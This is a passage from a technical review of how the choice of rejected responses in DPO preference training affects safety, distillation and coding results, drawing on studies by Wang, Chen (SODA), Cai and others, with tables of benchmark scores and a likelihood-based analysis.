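Wang and colleagues argue that models trained on pairs of GPT-4o's answers and their own learned a superficial cue instead of a rule about safety. The training loss for these pairs dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, whereas it fell slowly when both responses came from the model itself. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's almost completely. Across all the datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the two sets of responses were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. When they were very hard to separate, the paired responses may have differed too little in safety for the model to learn from them.

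They then tried to find the cue. For one model, pairs with a human-chosen response gave a success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt, so none of these features was the main cause. The evidence shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the models used it.

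The labeling method is another possible cause. In the three worst datasets, the label depended only on where a response came from, and nobody checked which response was safer. In the datasets with "best" and "worst" responses, a reward model chose both. Among these, using the model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models when GPT-4o rated the replies. When replies were judged by refusal phrases, the pool of eleven models did as well or better for all six. GPT-4o's rating is probably the better measure, since a reply can be harmless without refusing, but a model's own answers beat the large pool only by that measure.

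Razin and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained models on the models' own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused far less often after this training, but most of their pairs contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues picked the best and worst of several answers, which probably gave them more pairs that differed in safety.

*More is Less* also seems to conflict with Curci and colleagues' finding that pairs from many models work better than pairs from two, although both studies got their worst results when each side of the pair had a fixed source. When Curci and colleagues drew on nine models instead, the gain on IFEval for Qwen1.5-4B rose from zero to 9.1 points.

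### The student's own answer as the rejected one

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the output of a stronger one (the teacher). A common recipe uses the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the student's answer as the rejected one. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defends using the student's own answers as the rejected responses, arguing that other models' bad answers don't show what this student gets wrong.

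The student model answers every prompt once before any training. It then goes through SFT on GPT-5-Chat's answers, followed by DPO, which uses those same answers as chosen and the student's pre-training-run answers as rejected. The table gives scores on chat prompts for two students with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared each student's answers with its own, and a score of 50 means it judged them equal in quality.

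| Rejected responses | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| Student's own, from before training | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| The other student's | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| Student's own, resampled at step 100 of DPO | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Student's own, resampled at step 200 of DPO | 47.8 | 47.4 |

Training on the student's own answers gave results about a point better than training on those of an equally small model from another family, which supports the argument from relevance. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini's bad answers is weaker evidence because Chen and colleagues truncated those answers, and a student can learn to spot truncation without learning anything else.

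Using newer answers from the student made the results worse. Chen and colleagues explain that these answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. Pan and colleagues' theory suggests another reason, because DPO with rejected responses from the current model is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen ones. Consistent with this, both students scored close to the SFT-only level after the later resampling.

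### Wrong answers from smaller models

Cai and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *SODA*, tested the same recipe on tasks with checkable answers and reached a different conclusion. For students with 7 to 72 billion parameters, wrong programs written by smaller models worked better as rejected responses than the student's own wrong programs.

The students were Qwen2.5 models. Each went through SFT on 75,752 programming problems from the KoDCode dataset with solutions by GPT-4o, then DPO on another 24,248 problems. The chosen response was always a GPT-4o solution that passed every test, and the rejected response always failed at least one. The DPO runs differed only in which model wrote the rejected response. When it was the student, the response came from either the original model or the model after SFT, which is also DPO's reference model. A control run continued SFT on the chosen responses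 alone.

The table shows the percentage of correct programs on 5,000 new problems, with four sampled answers to each.

| Student | SFT | Continued SFT | DPO, own answers after SFT | DPO, own answers before SFT | DPO, smaller models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
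| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

All 18 combinations that used a smaller Qwen model did better than using the student's own answers, whether those came from before or after SFT. As in *SODA*, the student's answers from after SFT did worse than those from before it. For the students up to 32B, DPO on their own wrong answers did worse than training without rejected responses.

Using smaller models' answers helps less when the student always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling. Without sampling, the 72B student scored 68.3% after training on its own earlier answers and between 68.1% and 68.6% after training on smaller models' answers. Sampling lowered the 14B student's score by about 5 points if it had trained on its own answers from after SFT, but by less than 2 if it had trained on a 3B model's. Using a student's own answers as rejected responses therefore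 seems to hurt its accuracy more when it samples than when it picks the most likely token. That would make sense if DPO moved probability away from the student's usual answers without moving enough of it to correct ones.

Cai and colleagues also mixed the two sources, replacing a growing share of the 14B student's own pre-SFT answers with those of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| Share from the 1B model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
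|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs (%) | 59.7 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 63.3 |

In their simplified model of DPO, the usefulness of a rejected response $y$ is

$$k(x,y) = \langle \hat u,\; \bar\phi_0(x) - \phi(x,y) \rangle$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the response's list of features, $\bar\phi_0(x)$ is the average of those features over the responses it replaces, and $\hat u$ is the direction in which a small update most improves the task score. A mixture's average usefulness is the weighted average of the usefulness of its sources, so the early benefit should grow linearly with the 1B model's share. Measured accuracy rises with each increase in that share, but just over half of the gain comes from replacing the first quarter of the responses. A developer who already has a student's own answers might therefore get much of the benefit by replacing only some of them.

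The results are less uniform outside KoDCode. On four other programming benchmarks combined, the 32B student did worse with answers from two of the five smaller models than with its own pre-SFT answers. In mathematics, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, the 14B student scored 81.3% on MATH-500 with its own pre-SFT answers and 82.0% to 84.6% with those from smaller models. The 72B student scored 91.8% with its own answers and 91.5% to 92.7% with those from smaller models, so the advantage of using smaller models had nearly disappeared.

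Smaller models are also faster to sample from, though not by as much as their size suggests. Cai and colleagues estimate from parameter counts and response lengths that a 0.5B model needs about 1/24 of the computation of the 14B model. But in a timed run on an H100 processor, the 0.5B model took 1.22 hours and the 14B model took 2.37. The 1.5B model took 0.53 hours because it writes shorter answers.

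### Gibberish, wrong prompts and shuffled tokens

To find out what the smaller models' answers contribute, Cai and colleagues degraded them step by step. They first moved each wrong program to a different problem, renaming its main function to match and checking that it still failed. They then shuffled the moved program's tokens, which kept its vocabulary but left no working code. As a last control, they replaced the rejected responses with artificial gibberish of the same length.

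| Student | Continued SFT | Gibberish | Moved and shuffled | Moved to another problem | Original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Gibberish gave almost no improvement over continued SFT, except for the 7B student. Shuffled code did better than gibberish for every student, and intact programs for the wrong problem did better still. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on which mistake was made on which problem. Restoring the original pairing raised the 72B student's score by 1.2 points but didn't help the 7B student.

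These controls also show how much harm the student's own answers did. Replacing the 14B student's own pre-SFT answers with the 3B model's raised its accuracy by 3.1 points. Replacing them with gibberish would have raised it by 1.3 points, so only the other 1.7 came from something in the 3B model's programs.

This result weakens the argument that rejected responses should show the student its own mistakes. If that were the main benefit, the student's own wrong programs should have worked much better than gibberish, and moving a program to an unrelated problem should have removed most of its benefit. The result also weakens the case for minimal contrast, at least in programming, because a program written for another problem has very little in common with the chosen solution.

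### Likelihood under the reference model

Cai and colleagues suggest that the student's own answers fail because they are too likely under the reference model. They measure this with the average log-likelihood per token:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For the 14B student, $s$ averaged −0.09 on wrong answers it had generated itself after SFT and −0.38 on the 0.5B model's wrong answers. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities under the reference model of 92% and 68%, respectively. At every student size, sources with higher likelihood tended to give lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97, though each correlation is based on only five to eight sources.

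They illustrate the reasoning with a program that should return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another finds the largest but returns zero if that number is negative. Contrasting the correct program with the first teaches the model to choose the largest number. The second is a near miss that shares this step with the correct program, so the increase and decrease in the step's probability cancel, and the pair teaches only that returning zero is wrong. A near miss is more likely under a reference model that has just learned from correct programs.

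But the near miss would be more useful for a student that already finds the largest number and keeps adding the zero. So only an experiment can settle whether likely mistakes teach less.

For that experiment, each source wrote eight answers to every problem. Within each set of eight, Cai and colleagues standardised the scores to $\tilde s_j$ and picked answer $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\gamma \tilde s_j}$. A positive $\gamma$ favours unlikely answers, a negative one favours likely answers, and zero gives every answer the same chance. They kept only problems where the three picks passed the same share of tests and differed by at most 32 tokens in length. The table shows the 14B student's accuracy.

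| Source of rejected answers | Unlikely answers | Random | Likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.3 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| 1.5B | 63.1 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| 3B | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| 7B | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| 14B (student's own, before SFT) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.5 |

Answers that were unlikely under the reference model beat likely ones for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Since the likely and unlikely answers were matched on author, pass rate and length, this is good evidence that reference likelihood itself matters.

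Likelihood doesn't explain most of the difference between using the student's own answers and using smaller models' answers. The unlikely picks from the student's own answers and the random picks from the 3B model's had the same average likelihood, with $s$ at −0.36 for both, but the student scored 59.9% with its own and 62.9% with the 3B model's. Cai and colleagues haven't identified what else makes a model's own wrong answers poor rejected responses. A version of DPO that rebalances the pushes on the two responses didn't remove the difference.

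Family style probably isn't the missing factor. Cai and colleagues found that wrong programs written by three Llama models also worked better than the Qwen students' own wrong programs in all nine combinations they tried, even though another family's style should be easier to tell apart from the student's.

### Do these results apply to revised answers?

CLAIR uses the trained model's own answer as the rejected response, but it builds its pairs differently from Cai and colleagues, so their findings about smaller models are not clear evidence against it. In their experiments, GPT-4o wrote each chosen solution from scratch. Their pairs with the student's own answers are therefore closer to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' Stronger Preferred dataset, where DPO also made the model worse. In CLAIR, the chosen response is an edit of the rejected one, which would no longer be true if another model's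 answer replaced the rejected draft.

No one seems to have compared the two approaches directly. A fair test would use the same strong model to revise two sets of drafts, one by the model in training and one by a smaller model, and then run training separately on each set of draft-revision pairs. The smaller model's drafts should be less likely under the reference model. But a light revision keeps much of its draft, so the chosen responses would probably be worse too, which could cancel the benefit of using the smaller model.

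The kind of task may matter as well. *SODA* tested chat answers that nobody had checked for errors, and compared the student only with another model of the same size. Cai and colleagues used programs and mathematical solutions that had failed a check. Neither group tried rejected chat answers from a model smaller than the student. Both used DPO or close variants of it. In the Llama-3 experiment, revised pairs barely helped under DPO but worked best with APO-zero on the same questions. A test of smaller models' drafts would therefore have to include a loss like APO-zero, because the damage from a model's own answers may come partly from DPO.
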